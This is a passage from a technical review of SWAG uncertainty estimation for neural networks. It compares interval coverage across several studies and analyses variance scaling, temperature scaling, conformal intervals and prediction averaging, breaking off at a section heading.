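SWAG intervals can come close to their nominal coverage without a noise output. *Uncertainty-aware neural emulation reveals climate-resilient maize traits at scale* describes a network that imitates APSIM, a slow simulation of crop growth. The researchers trained the network on 1.8 million simulations and tested it on another 200,000. SWAG's 95% intervals contained 95.67% of the test values. Coverage for the 13 individual outputs, such as grain weight and days to maturity, ranged from 92.51% to 98.07%.

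These intervals appear to include neither observation noise nor a fitted scale. The researchers describe only the mean and standard deviation of 30 sampled networks, and the reported mean width, 0.798, is almost exactly that of a normal 95% interval with the mean standard deviation, 0.203. Noise matters less here than in most regression problems because the outcomes come from a simulation rather than measurements. The remaining error is mostly the network's failure to reproduce the simulation exactly.

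SWAG's spread is large enough to cover that failure, but probably because it is wider than the posterior. The network has fewer than 200,000 weights. If its misfit is treated as noise, the formula used for ClimaX implies that an exact posterior would have a variance of less than 1% of the mean squared error, and its 95% intervals would contain only about 14% of outcomes. SWAG's mean variance was about 72% of the mean squared error. The calculation is rough, but the gap is so large that SWAG's good coverage almost certainly depends on its Gaussian being much wider than the posterior.

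The learning rate is a likely reason for the extra width. It cycled between 0.01 and 0.03 during collection, which used SGD with a momentum of 0.9. The researchers explain that this high rate made the sampled networks more varied but reduced accuracy somewhat. The root-mean-square error rose from 0.237 to 0.257 (in units of each output's standard deviation). They do not report choosing the rate to obtain 95% coverage.

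The match at 95% may not hold at other levels. If the errors were normal, a predictive variance of 72% of the mean squared error would give a 95% interval coverage of about 90%. The actual errors are mostly small, with a few large ones. Their mean absolute value is 0.148, compared with 0.205 for normal errors with the same root mean square. With errors like these, a 50% interval can easily contain too many outcomes while a 99% interval contains too few. A PIT histogram would show whether this happens, but the paper reports coverage only at 95%.

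The intervals do carry some information about individual predictions. Across test cases, the correlation between the mean standard deviation and the mean absolute error was 0.47. When the researchers searched for maize traits that would withstand a changing climate, they therefore discarded predictions of grain yield whose standard deviation was 40% or more of the mean.

### Intervals that are too wide

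*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* tested SWAG on forecasts of fine-particle pollution in Beijing, using a small recurrent network trained on 29,213 examples. After training with Adam, the researchers ran 25 epochs of SGD to collect weight snapshots, then drew 250 networks from the fitted Gaussian. The SWAG intervals covered 97.3% of outcomes, with a mean width of 87.0 and a root-mean-square error of 17.3 for the forecasts. Intervals from the paper's own low-rank method covered 79.0%.

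The reported numbers make it possible to work out where the width came from. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 22.2 has a 95% interval 87.0 wide. With a root-mean-square error of 17.3, its NLL would be

$$\tfrac12\log(2\pi)+\log 22.2+\frac{17.3^2}{2\times22.2^2}\approx4.32,$$

and the paper reports 4.323. This agreement implies a nominal level of 95% and nearly the same standard deviation for every forecast. The spread of sampled networks normally changes from input to input, so a constant total suggests that a fixed noise variance makes up most of it. The network has only one output and cannot supply that variance itself. The intervals are about 28% wider than the overall error requires, but the excess probably belongs to the noise estimate and not to SWAG's Gaussian.

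SWAG itself causes a more extreme kind of excess when the training set is very small. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, trained small networks on between 30 and 500 examples, using 50 random training sets of each size. Each network output a prediction and a noise variance. The table gives SWAG's results on artificial data.

| Training examples | Runs that converged | Coverage at nominal 90% | Mean width |
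|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 58% | 91.5% | 7.98 |
| 50 | 88% | 89.3% | 5.83 |
| 100 | 98% | 92.2% | 2.92 |
| 200 | 100% | 79.6% | 0.96 |
| 500 | 100% | 55.6% | 0.41 |

With 30 examples, SWAG's intervals are very wide, although their coverage looks excellent. Conformal prediction, which sets the width from errors on held-out data, reached 91.9% coverage with intervals 2.21 wide, little more than a quarter as wide as SWAG's. SWAG's CRPS was 1.40, while the other methods scored between 0.22 and 0.31. SWAG's coverage also varied widely between training sets, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. These figures exclude the 42% of runs that failed, so they overstate SWAG's performance.

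Zhan and colleagues attribute the width of the intervals to the path of SGD. With so few examples, the gradients are weak and noisy, so the weights wander instead of staying near a minimum, and SWAG records this movement as variance. The theory of the stationary distribution does not apply to such a run because the weights never reach a stationary distribution.

At 500 examples the problem is the opposite one, and the noise output did not prevent it. A single network with the same two outputs covered less than 5% of outcomes at every training size, with intervals of almost no width. Its noise variance had collapsed, as can happen when a network overfits. The SWAG networks may have suffered from the same fault. Their learning rate also decayed along a cosine curve while SWAG collected snapshots, which would have reduced the spread of the weights. Zhan and colleagues blame SWAG's poor NLL at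 this size on too much spread, but coverage of 55.6% at a nominal 90% points to too little. (The NLL they give for 500 examples is identical to the one for 30, down to its standard deviation, so it may be a copying error.)

Results on real data were mixed. As the training set grew from 30 to 500 examples, coverage fell from 90% to 51% on Concrete and from 86% to 74% on Kin8nm. On Energy, coverage stayed between 91% and 93% up to 200 examples, the largest size tested, but SWAG's CRPS was 0.35, compared with 0.09 to 0.14 for the other methods. Either the intervals were far too wide or the predictions were poor, and both problems can occur even when coverage is good.

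### What could explain the differences

| Study | Noise term | Weights covered | Nominal level | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yadav and colleagues, ClimaX | No | Adapters only | 95% | 8.9% |
| Yadav and colleagues, TimesFM, one window | No | Adapters only | 95% | 13.5% |
| Yadav and colleagues, eight UCI datasets | No | All | 90% | 26% to 96% |
| Maddox and colleagues, UCI datasets | Yes, a network output | All | 95% | 89.8% to 96.7% |
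| *Uncertainty-aware neural emulation reveals climate-resilient maize traits at scale* | None described | All | 95% | 95.7% |
| *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, Beijing | Yes, apparently constant | All | 95% (inferred) | 97.3% |
| Zhan and colleagues, artificial data | Yes, a network output | All | 90% | 91.5% falling to 55.6% |
| Zhan and colleagues, four real datasets | Yes, a network output | All | 90% | 51% to 94% |

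The lack of a noise term is the most plausible single explanation for low coverage. The worst results come from intervals that omit this term when the inputs do not fully determine the outcome. The maize emulator is an exception, but it is consistent with this explanation because a simulation's output contains little noise. The results of Zhan and colleagues show that including a noise output is not enough if the network learns too small a variance.

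The restriction to adapters may have lowered coverage for ClimaX and TimesFM, but it cannot explain the low coverage on Wine or Power Plant, where SWAG was applied to the whole network. ClimaX and TimesFM also differ from the UCI networks in size, pretraining and type of data, and no experiment varies these factors separately. No experiment isolates the effect of the optimiser either. The emulator used a high cyclical learning rate and had enough spread, while Zhan and colleagues used a decaying rate and found too little spread at the larger training sizes. This agrees with the theory, but the two studies also differ in almost every other way.

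The effect of the amount of training data is easier to judge, because Zhan and colleagues varied it while keeping the network and the method the same. Coverage fell as the training set grew on the artificial data, on Concrete and, less steadily, on Kin8nm. Weight uncertainty should shrink with more data. But with a fixed number of epochs, a larger training set also means more SGD steps, so the networks had longer to settle and perhaps to overfit.

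SWAG's coverage also varies widely between datasets, so results on one or two are a poor guide to its coverage on another. At the largest training size tested for each dataset, Zhan and colleagues measured coverage of 94% on Yacht, 92% on Energy, 74% on Kin8nm and 51% on Concrete. Yadav and colleagues measured 96%, 70%, 61% and 47% on the same four UCI datasets, in that order, although they used a different kind of network and no noise output.

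The 2019 test by Maddox and colleagues comes closest to a controlled comparison of the noise term. It included a single SGD network with the same noise output as SWAG but no weight uncertainty. That network covered nearly as many outcomes as SWAG, so the noise output accounts for nearly all of SWAG's coverage in that test.

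## Enlarging the covariance and other corrections

The most direct remedy for narrow SWAG intervals is to multiply the covariance by a number above 1 before sampling networks. This requires no new training, because the mean and the stored deviations stay the same. Other corrections change the predictions or the interval and leave the weights unchanged.

### The variance scale

Call the multiplier the variance scale, $s$. The networks then come from

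$$q_s(\theta)=\mathcal N\Big(\theta_{\text{SWA}},\ s\cdot\tfrac12\big(\Sigma_{\text{diag}}+\Sigma_{\text{low-rank}}\big)\Big),$$

and $s=1$ gives standard SWAG. Multiplying the covariance by $s$ multiplies every deviation from the mean by $\sqrt s$. If $\delta$ is a deviation drawn from standard SWAG, the linear approximation gives

$$f(x;\theta_{\text{SWA}}+\sqrt s\,\delta)\approx f(x;\theta_{\text{SWA}})+\sqrt s\,J(x)\,\delta .$$

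The standard deviation of the predictions and the width of their intervals therefore grow as $\sqrt s$, so doubling the width requires four times the covariance.

The rule applies only to the spread that comes from the weights. If the interval also includes observation noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the total variance is $\sigma^2+s\,v(x)$, where $v(x)$ is the variance of the prediction across weights at $s=1$. If the standard deviation is 1 for the noise and 0.3 across weights, quadrupling the covariance widens the interval by only 12%.

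Some studies instead apply the scale to the plain sum of the two matrices, so their scale of 0.5 corresponds to $s=1$ and their scale of 1 to $s=2$.

### Two sweeps

The learning rate determines the size of SWAG's covariance. To separate the two, Maddox and colleagues replaced the factor ½ with other values and measured the NLL of a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100. Values of 0.25 and 0.5, which correspond to $s=0.5$ and $s=1$, gave the best likelihood. Enlarging the covariance made this classifier's predictions worse.

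That result is a poor guide for a regression network that outputs a single number, because all of the spread in its predictions has to come from the sampled weights.

Yadav and colleagues tested that case on the weather model ClimaX. They doubled the scale six times while keeping the trained model fixed. Widths and errors are in m²/s².

| Scale | Coverage at nominal 95% | W1 | Mean width | RMSE |
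|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.9% | 0.215 | 47.4 | 265.73 |
| 2 | 12.3% | 0.210 | 64.9 | 265.43 |
| 4 | 17.0% | 0.202 | 89.2 | 265.01 |
| 8 | 23.3% | 0.190 | 123.0 | 264.45 |
| 16 | 32.0% | 0.174 | 171.3 | 263.86 |
| 32 | 44.5% | 0.149 | 247.7 | 263.93 |
| 64 | 60.4% | 0.116 | 379.6 | 267.44 |

The width grew 8.0 times from the first row to the last, matching the predicted $\sqrt{64}$, but the match is partly luck. Each doubling of the scale should multiply the width by 1.41. The first four doublings multiplied it by 1.37 to 1.39 and the last by 1.53, so the network was no longer responding linearly by the end of the sweep.

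If the errors were normal, 95% coverage would need intervals about 1,040 wide, 22 times their unscaled width. By the same rule, the scale would then have to be about $22^2$, or roughly 480, more than seven times the largest scale in the sweep. This estimate is rough because the errors are not quite normal. If they were, and the intervals were all equally wide, a scale of 64 would have covered 52% of outcomes, but it covered 60%.

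### Whether better tuning would have helped

Yadav and colleagues conclude from the sweep that SWAG's narrow spread on ClimaX "is not a tuning artifact". The table only partly supports this. Each doubling of the scale improved W1 by more than the one before, so the sweep stopped while calibration was still improving. Accuracy had begun to fall, but only slightly. At a scale of 64, the RMSE was 1.4% above its lowest value and 0.6% above the unscaled one. Results on the test years were almost the same, with 60.9% coverage and a W1 of 0.116.

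The sweep also varied only one setting and used the same snapshots throughout, so the learning rate and stored deviations stayed fixed. Changing those could alter which predictions vary most, as well as how much they vary overall.

Still, a much larger scale would probably have damaged the forecasts. To see why, add the next term to the linear approximation:

$$f(x;\theta_{\text{SWA}}+\sqrt s\,\delta)\approx f(x;\theta_{\text{SWA}})+\sqrt s\,J\delta+\frac s2\,\delta^{\top}H_f\,\delta ,$$

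where $H_f$ contains the second derivatives of the prediction with respect to the weights. Positive and negative deviations are equally likely, so the linear term averages to zero over many draws. The quadratic term does not. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of standard SWAG, the average prediction becomes

$$\mathbb E\big[f\big]\approx f(x;\theta_{\text{SWA}})+\frac s2\,\text{Tr}(H_f\,\Sigma),$$

which moves away from the SWA prediction in proportion to $s$. A small move can improve the forecast, as it did on ClimaX up to a scale of 16, but a large one overshoots.

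Enlarging the covariance also makes the individual networks worse. In the plots by Maddox and colleagues, the loss rises with distance from the SWA mean along the main directions of SWAG's covariance. At a scale of 480, the sampled weights would lie about 22 times as far from the mean as in standard SWAG. This is well outside the region that SGD explored, and nothing in the training procedure ensures that networks there predict well.

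The average prediction shifts in proportion to $s$, so its squared error contains a term in $s^2$. A parabola through the squared errors at scales of 16, 32 and 64 gives an RMSE of about 560 at a scale of 480, roughly twice the original. Extrapolating that far is unreliable, but the result suggests that SWAG could not have reached 95% coverage on ClimaX by increasing the scale without losing much of its accuracy. The intervals would also have to be wider than 1,040 to cover the larger errors.

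The missing observation noise is a stronger reason to doubt that a better scale would solve the problem. Without that noise, even an exact posterior over the adapters would have given very narrow intervals here. A scale of 480 uses random changes to the weights to represent variation in the weather that the inputs don't determine.

### Stretching the predictions instead

Temperature scaling widens the intervals without moving the weights any further. Yadav and colleagues draw networks from standard SWAG, compute the average prediction $\bar y$, and replace each sampled prediction $\hat y^{(i)}$ with

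$$\bar y+T\big(\hat y^{(i)}-\bar y\big).$$

They fit the single number $T$, the temperature, on held-out data. The stretched samples still average to $\bar y$, so the RMSE of the average prediction cannot change. Their spread grows by exactly $T$, even if the network is nonlinear. While the network does respond linearly, a temperature of $T$ has the same effect on the spread as a variance scale of $T^2$. (In classification, the same name refers to rescaling a network's logits.)

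On ClimaX, temperature scaling reduced SWAG's W1 from 0.225 to 0.068, averaged over 20 runs. This is well below the 0.116 achieved with the largest variance scale, and it took only 1.3 hours of extra computation. The range from the smallest to the largest of the 19 samples, a nominal 90% interval, widened to 1,040 m²/s². For the summer forecasts, it widened from 35 to 1,020 m²/s², so the temperature was about 29, equivalent to a variance scale of roughly 850.

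The correction also changed the PIT histogram from a U shape to a hump, because too many outcomes now fell near the middle of the samples. But the 90% ranges were only slightly too wide, containing 92% to 93% of outcomes across SWAG and the four other baselines.

### Size and shape

A forecast can have about the right coverage at high levels and still be much too wide at middle levels. For example, suppose forecast errors in two cities both have a standard deviation of 1, but SWAG's samples have a standard deviation of 0.02 in the first city and 0.08 in the second. A temperature of 42 then gives 95% coverage overall.

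| | First city | Second city | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation after scaling | 0.84 | 3.36 | |
| Coverage at nominal 95% | 90% | 100% | 95% |
| Coverage at nominal 50% | 43% | 98% | 70% |
| Width of the 95% interval | 3.3 | 13.2 | 8.2 |

The correct width is 3.9 in both cities. The temperature corrected the average coverage at one nominal level, but the second city's intervals are still four times as wide as the first city's. No other temperature can change that ratio, and neither can a variance scale as long as the network responds linearly.

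SWAG's spread on ClimaX shows signs of the same problem. After temperature scaling, the root-mean-square of the samples' standard deviation was 393, about one and a half times the forecast error. If the samples were roughly normal, the mean width of 1,040 implies that the ordinary average of that standard deviation was only about 280. The large gap between these averages means that the spread varied greatly between places and forecasts. This variation is useful if the spread is large where the errors are large, but the hump suggests that much of the spread was in the wrong places.

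Yadav and colleagues explain the hump by noting that a temperature widens every forecast by the same factor, while the spread of Stochastic Attention varies with the input. But SWAG's spread also varies with the input, and the temperature preserves this variation, including any errors in it.

A poor shape did more harm on TimesFM, the time-series model. Temperature scaling raised the baselines' coverage on the main test from 4–34% to 93–96%. Across all eight combinations of dataset and forecast length, SWAG's scaled 95% intervals had an average width of 5.3 standard deviations of the training series. If SWAG's errors were normal, its mean absolute error of 0.41 would require a width of only about 2.0. If a series were normal and its distribution never changed, an interval 3.9 wide would contain 95% of its values without any forecast. The real series do change over time, so this is only a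 guide, but intervals 5.3 wide are of little practical use.

### Adding noise or using conformal intervals

Adding a separate noise term can also bring an interval to the right size. On ClimaX, the validation error has a root-mean-square of 266 and SWAG's samples have a standard deviation of about 12, so the noise variance would be $266^2-12^2$. SWAG would then account for 0.2% of the total variance, and all intervals would have practically the same width. If the errors were normal, a 90% interval would be about 875 wide, compared with 1,040 for the temperature-scaled samples. The noise term is the better choice when the variation in SWAG's spread across inputs poorly matches the size of the errors, because temperature scaling magnifies that variation while constant noise makes it almost irrelevant.

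Wu and Politis (2025), in *Calibration Prediction Interval for Non-parametric Regression and Neural Networks*, describe what an interval of this kind guarantees. Their benchmark is

$$\hat\mu(x)\pm z\sqrt{\hat\kappa(x)-\hat\mu(x)^2},$$

where $\hat\mu$ estimates the mean outcome for input $x$, $\hat\kappa$ estimates the mean squared outcome, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The square root is the estimated standard deviation of the noise. As the amount of data grows, the coverage approaches the nominal level, provided that the outcomes are normal for any given input and both estimates converge to the truth.

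There is no such guarantee for a finite dataset. In simulations by Wu and Politis, these intervals covered too few outcomes even when the outcomes were normally distributed and the sample was large, because they ignored the uncertainty in the estimates. SWAG has the opposite problem, since it includes uncertainty in the weights but omits the noise. Including both is better justified than inflating one to replace the other.

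Wu and Politis instead train a separate network for each of many thresholds to estimate the probability that the outcome lies below that threshold. The interval runs between two thresholds whose estimated probabilities differ by at least the nominal level. Its width can vary with the input, and the method doesn't assume normal outcomes, but it requires training many networks.

Split conformal prediction offers a guarantee for finite samples. For a 90% interval, it works as follows:

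1. Train a network and set aside $n$ examples that it has not seen.
2. Compute the absolute error $|y_i-f(x_i)|$ on each of them.
3. Sort the errors and let $q$ be the one at position $0.9\,(n+1)$, rounded up. With 99 examples, that is the 90th smallest.
4. For every new input, report the interval $f(x)\pm q$.

If the new example and the held-out ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally probable, the new error is equally likely to take any rank among them. The interval therefore contains the outcome with a probability of at least 90%, however poor the network's predictions are. This probability is an average over inputs, so the intervals may still be too narrow for some kinds of input and too wide for others. The procedure also gives only an interval at one chosen level, not a full predictive distribution.

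Yadav and colleagues applied it to an ordinary network on the eight UCI datasets, and the nominal 90% intervals covered between 88% and 91% of outcomes. They compared the widths of these intervals and those of temperature-scaled SWAG with the widths from Stochastic Attention, so the two corrections can also be compared with each other. The scaled SWAG intervals were 7% to 37% wider on seven of the datasets and about three and a half times as wide on Naval, where SWAG predicted poorly.

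This result is unfavourable for SWAG as a source of intervals. Conformal intervals have the same width for every input, so a method that can identify less certain predictions should be able to produce narrower intervals on average. The two had similar but not identical coverage. On the five datasets with the largest errors, the scaled baselines covered 89% to 93%, so slightly higher coverage may explain some of the smaller differences in width.

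The two approaches can also be combined by dividing each held-out error by SWAG's standard deviation for that input before sorting. The interval then becomes $\bar y(x)\pm q\,\sigma_{\text{SWAG}}(x)$. This keeps the conformal guarantee and the relative sizes of SWAG's standard deviations across inputs, but if those relative sizes are poor, the intervals will be inefficient in the same way as after temperature scaling.

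### How other studies choose the scale

Many users of SWAG do not adjust the scale. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces*, *UQ-ARMED* and *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2024) all give the covariance with the standard factor of ½. Maddox and colleagues also kept the factor at ½ in their main comparisons, although they tuned the scale of a competing Laplace approximation on validation data for every network and dataset. *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* (2026) uses a fixed scale of 2.0 in its main experiments and reports that tuning it would improve calibration further.

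*Uncertainty Tube Visualization of Particle Trajectories* (2025) controls the spread through the training settings instead. It recommends lowering SWAG's learning rate if the uncertainty is too high everywhere. If SGD takes too few steps to explore the weights, the predictions show no uncertainty. With enough steps, the spread remained reasonable even at a learning rate of $10^{-8}$, though at that rate it may reflect the weights' drift more than their fluctuation. Each new learning rate also requires another training run, whereas changing a variance scale does not.

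Researchers who tune the scale don't always aim for coverage. Nasution, Elliot and Allmendinger (2026), in *Bayesian Generative Adversarial Networks via Gaussian Approximation for Tabular Data Synthesis*, use SWAG to generate artificial census records that resemble real ones without revealing anyone's data. They tried scale factors of 0.25, 0.5 (the usual value) and 1, and chose among them using a score that weights the usefulness of the records at 75% and privacy at 25%. This suits their purpose, but a factor chosen this way won't necessarily give predictive intervals the right coverage.

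The most direct use of coverage is in cosmology. In *Robust Simulation-Based Inference in Cosmology with Bayesian Neural Networks*, Lemos, Cranmer and colleagues (2022) trained networks on simulations of the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe. The networks take the strength of its fluctuations at different angular scales and output a probability distribution over five properties of the universe, such as its expansion rate. The researchers then added noise to the fine angular scales of the validation simulations to imitate an effect missing from the training simulations.

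They sampled networks with the covariance scaled by several factors and plotted the measured coverage at every nominal level. Factors of 0.1 and 0.5, the standard value, gave overconfident distributions. A factor of 1, which doubles the standard covariance, gave mostly underconfident ones, and they chose it because they preferred underconfidence to overconfidence. Trying a new factor takes little time because it requires no retraining.

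Without the added noise, however, sampling the weights of one of their networks made it very underconfident, even with a small factor. The network had been well calibrated on ordinary simulations before any weight sampling. Lemos and colleagues attribute the underconfidence to the use of averaged weights. If they are right, shrinking the covariance further would not help, because the Gaussian would still be centred on the average.

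The appropriate scale therefore depends on the data as well as the network. Lemos and colleagues could find a good value for the noisy case because they knew what noise to add to the validation simulations. No such validation set exists for an effect that nobody has anticipated.

### Corrections on unfamiliar data

Temperature scaling and conformal prediction both rely on held-out errors, so they work only as well as those errors represent future ones. Yadav and colleagues tested temperature scaling under a mild change and a severe one.

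For the mild change, they fitted ClimaX's temperature without any summer data and then tested it on June to August of 2017 and 2018. SWAG's W1 was 0.0619, almost the same as the 0.0622 with a full year of data. Leaving out winter and testing on winter gave 0.0620 instead of 0.0622. For the 10% of forecasts with the most extreme pressure patterns, W1 was 0.060 in summer and 0.069 in winter. All the baselines' temperatures changed by at most 1.4%, and in this respect they were more stable than Stochastic Attention, whose W1 rose from 0.041 to 0.053 when winter was missing. But the weather model itself had trained on every season, so only the correction was fitted without data from the test season.

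The severe change was the extrapolation test on the UCI datasets, in which neither the training data nor the held-out data includes the highest values of one input. The values in the last column should be 90%.

| Dataset | W1 before scaling | W1 after scaling | Coverage after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power Plant | 0.172 | 0.049 | 90% |
| Kin8nm | 0.121 | 0.054 | 90% |
| Wine | 0.186 | 0.060 | 92% |
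| Protein | 0.172 | 0.067 | 92% |
| Concrete | 0.211 | 0.125 | 79% |
| Yacht | 0.212 | 0.206 | 71% |
| Naval | 0.290 | 0.286 | 69% |
| Energy | 0.475 | 0.467 | 12% |

The temperature worked well on four datasets but barely improved W1 on three. On Wine and Protein, the network makes large errors even on familiar inputs, so choosing the temperature on held-out data produces wide intervals, and these remain wide enough outside the training range. On Energy, the network is very accurate on familiar inputs, so the chosen temperature is modest. Spreading the samples further from their average does not remove the large bias beyond the training range, so only an extremely large temperature could make them reach the outcomes, and there is no reason to choose one based on the held-out data.

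Maddox and colleagues found a similar limit for classifiers. A temperature fitted on CIFAR-10 reduced the SWA network's expected calibration error on the unfamiliar STL-10 images by only 0.004, about a tenth of the improvement SWAG achieved without any fitted correction.

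## Averaging predictions within one run and across several

Averaging the class probabilities of many sampled networks makes an image classifier's overconfident predictions less extreme. In regression, averaging the predicted numbers can move the centre of an interval but doesn't widen it.

### What averaging does to a class probability

The last layer of a two-label classifier produces a logit $z$, which can be any number, and the function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns it into a probability. If the sampled networks' logits for one image follow a normal distribution with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, the average of their probabilities is only about 0.87, although a logit of 3 corresponds to a probability of 0.95. The average is lower because the curve flattens near 1, so a logit one standard deviation above the mean raises the probability only to 0.99, while a logit one standard deviation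 below lowers it to 0.73.

For normal logits with mean $m$ and variance $v$, a standard approximation is

$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}\right]\approx\frac{1}{1+e^{-z^*}},\qquad z^*=\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}} .$$

The new logit $z^*$ has the same sign as $m$ but is closer to zero, so the predicted label stays the same and the confidence falls. Temperature scaling also divides the logits, but it uses the same divisor for every image, whereas averaging uses a larger divisor when the networks disagree more about the image. Suppose two images both have a mean logit of 3, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first and 4 for the second. Their averaged probabilities are about 0.95 and 0.75, while temperature scaling applied to the mean logit would give both images the same probability.

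With more than two labels, the effect is easiest to state in terms of entropy $H$, a measure of how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the labels. If $p_s$ is the prediction of network $s$ and $\bar p$ is the average over $S$ networks, then

$$H(\bar p)=\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}H(p_s)+\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\text{KL}(p_s\,\|\,\bar p).$$

The last term, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the networks disagree and is zero only if they all give the same probabilities. Averaging adds exactly this much entropy whether or not the original confidence was too high, so it helps an overconfident classifier and can harm one that is already well calibrated.

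### The image results of 2019

Maddox and colleagues measured the expected calibration error (lower is better) of SWAG and competing methods on three image datasets. "SWA with temperature" is the SWA network with its logits divided by a temperature fitted on validation images.

| Images and network | SGD | SWA | SWA with temperature | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.048 | 0.041 | 0.037 | 0.016 |
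| CIFAR-10, PreResNet-164 | 0.026 | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.017 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 0.187 | 0.151 | 0.029 | 0.040 |
| CIFAR-100, PreResNet-164 | 0.101 | 0.070 | 0.018 | 0.059 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.048 | 0.068 | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-161 | 0.055 | 0.051 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 0.048 | 0.061 | 0.018 | 0.028 |

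The largest improvement was for VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, where the calibration error fell from 0.187 with SGD to 0.151 with SWA and 0.040 with SWAG. Accuracy was almost the same with SWA (74.3%) and SWAG (74.8%). This is consistent with the formula for two labels, which suggests that sampling around the SWA mean mostly changes how confident the predictions are, not which label comes first. Averaging the weights alone does not reliably improve calibration, since SWA had a larger calibration error than SGD on two of the eight networks.

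SWAG did not always give the best results. A fitted temperature gave a lower error on five of the eight networks, but fitting it requires validation data, which SWAG does not need. On CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics had an error of 0.008 and a Laplace approximation 0.009, about half of SWAG's error. For the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, the SWA network had little overconfidence, and SWAG slightly worsened its NLL, from 0.108 to 0.112.

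SWAG did better on NLL, where it beat the temperature-scaled SWA network in seven of the eight cases. But replacing the snapshots with a Gaussian sometimes lost useful information. For VGG-16, averaging the predictions of the SGD snapshots gave a lower NLL than SWAG on both CIFAR datasets (0.898 against 0.948 on CIFAR-100). On the two larger networks, averaging the snapshots' predictions did clearly worse than SWAG.

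SWAG was better calibrated than temperature scaling on the unfamiliar STL-10 images for VGG-16 as well as for the WideResNet. For VGG-16, the SWA network's calibration error was 0.208 without temperature scaling and 0.209 with a temperature fitted on CIFAR-10, while SWAG reduced it to 0.146. Disagreement among sampled networks can grow as images become less familiar, whereas a fitted temperature stays the same. SWAG's predictions were still poorly calibrated on STL-10, with an error about nine times as large as on CIFAR-10.

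The two-label example also shows why about three draws were enough to match SWA's NLL. The probabilities from individual draws have a standard deviation of about 0.19 around their mean of 0.87, so the standard error of their average is 0.11 with three draws and 0.03 with 30. The first few draws leave the probability for any one image imprecise, but they already remove much of the overconfidence when averaged over many images.

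### In regression, only the centre improves

Suppose five sampled networks predict 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2, and the outcome is 12. Their average is 10, with a squared error of 4.00, while the individual networks have an average squared error of 4.02. Averaging has improved the prediction slightly, but the samples still run only from 9.8 to 10.2. In general, if $f_s$ is the prediction of network $s$ and $\bar f$ is the average,

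$$(\bar f-y)^2=\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}(f_s-y)^2-\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}(f_s-\bar f)^2 .$$

The gain in squared error equals the variance of the samples. Networks that nearly agree therefore give intervals that are too narrow and also leave little for averaging to improve. (The comparison is with a typical sampled network. The average can still be less accurate than the single network at the SWA mean.)

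The weather model ClimaX is an extreme case. SWAG's samples had a standard deviation of about 12 m²/s², while the error was 266 m²/s², so averaging reduced the error by only about 0.1%.

Yadav and colleagues split the CRPS on ClimaX into an error term, which is the average distance between a sample and the outcome, and a credit for spread, which is half the average distance between two samples. If a forecast is right, the outcome behaves like one more sample, so the two average distances are equal and the credit should be half of the error term. With 19 samples, the expected share falls to 47% because the estimate also counts each sample's zero distance from itself.

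| Method | Error term | Credit for spread | CRPS | Credit as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 172.2 | 5.4 | 166.8 | 3% |
| MultiSWAG | 171.9 | 5.8 | 166.1 | 3% |
| Contextual Dropout | 201.4 | 61.4 | 139.9 | 30% |
| Stochastic Attention | 256.7 | 103.1 | 153.6 | 40% |

(Contextual Dropout is a form of dropout that learns from each input how much of the network to switch off.)

Even with so little spread, SWAG has a much better CRPS than two other baselines, which scored 241 and 377. Their samples were more widely spread, but their predictions were less accurate. SWAG's CRPS is still much worse than it would be with the correct spread. If the errors were normal, a forecast with SWAG's centre and the correct spread at every place and time would have a CRPS of about 121, because the CRPS of a correct normal forecast is the mean absolute error divided by $\sqrt2$.

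### Why networks from one run agree

SWAG samples from one region of low loss, whereas networks trained from different starting points usually end up in separate regions. The straight line between two such networks passes through weights with high loss, although earlier work has found curved paths of low loss between them. A single Gaussian cannot follow such a curve, so one wide enough to include both networks would also include the high-loss weights between them.

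Two networks can have very different weights and still make the same predictions, because reordering the hidden units changes the weights but not the predictions. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, therefore compared networks by their predictions. They trained image classifiers from several random starting points and also sampled networks around individual solutions in four ways: moving in random directions, applying dropout, drawing from a diagonal Gaussian fitted to recent weights, and drawing from a low-rank Gaussian fitted to them. The sampled networks could be far from the original solution in weight space, but their predictions remained similar to those of the original.

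Damaging a network can easily make its predictions differ from another network's, so Fort and colleagues plotted disagreement against accuracy. Independently trained networks disagreed more than equally accurate networks sampled from a single run. The gap was larger for harder image datasets and more powerful networks.

They also applied a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence among five networks from each source. The training images contained no house numbers, so a good set of networks should disagree about them.

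| Source of the five networks | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Independent training runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| One training run | 0.153 |
| Low-rank Gaussian with five directions | 0.087 |
| Diagonal Gaussian | 0.034 |

Independent networks disagreed 4.4 times as much as draws from the low-rank Gaussian and 11 times as much as draws from the diagonal one. (The published formula sums over the five networks instead of averaging, which doesn't affect these ratios.) Even networks from a single run disagreed more than draws from either Gaussian, so fitting a Gaussian can lose some of the variety within a run.

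These Gaussians resemble SWAG's but keep the diagonal and low-rank matrices separate. Fort and colleagues also trained this classifier with the Adam optimiser and halved the learning rate every ten epochs, which would have reduced the spread of the late weights. The gap may therefore be smaller for properly run SWAG than in the table.

### One Gaussian for each run

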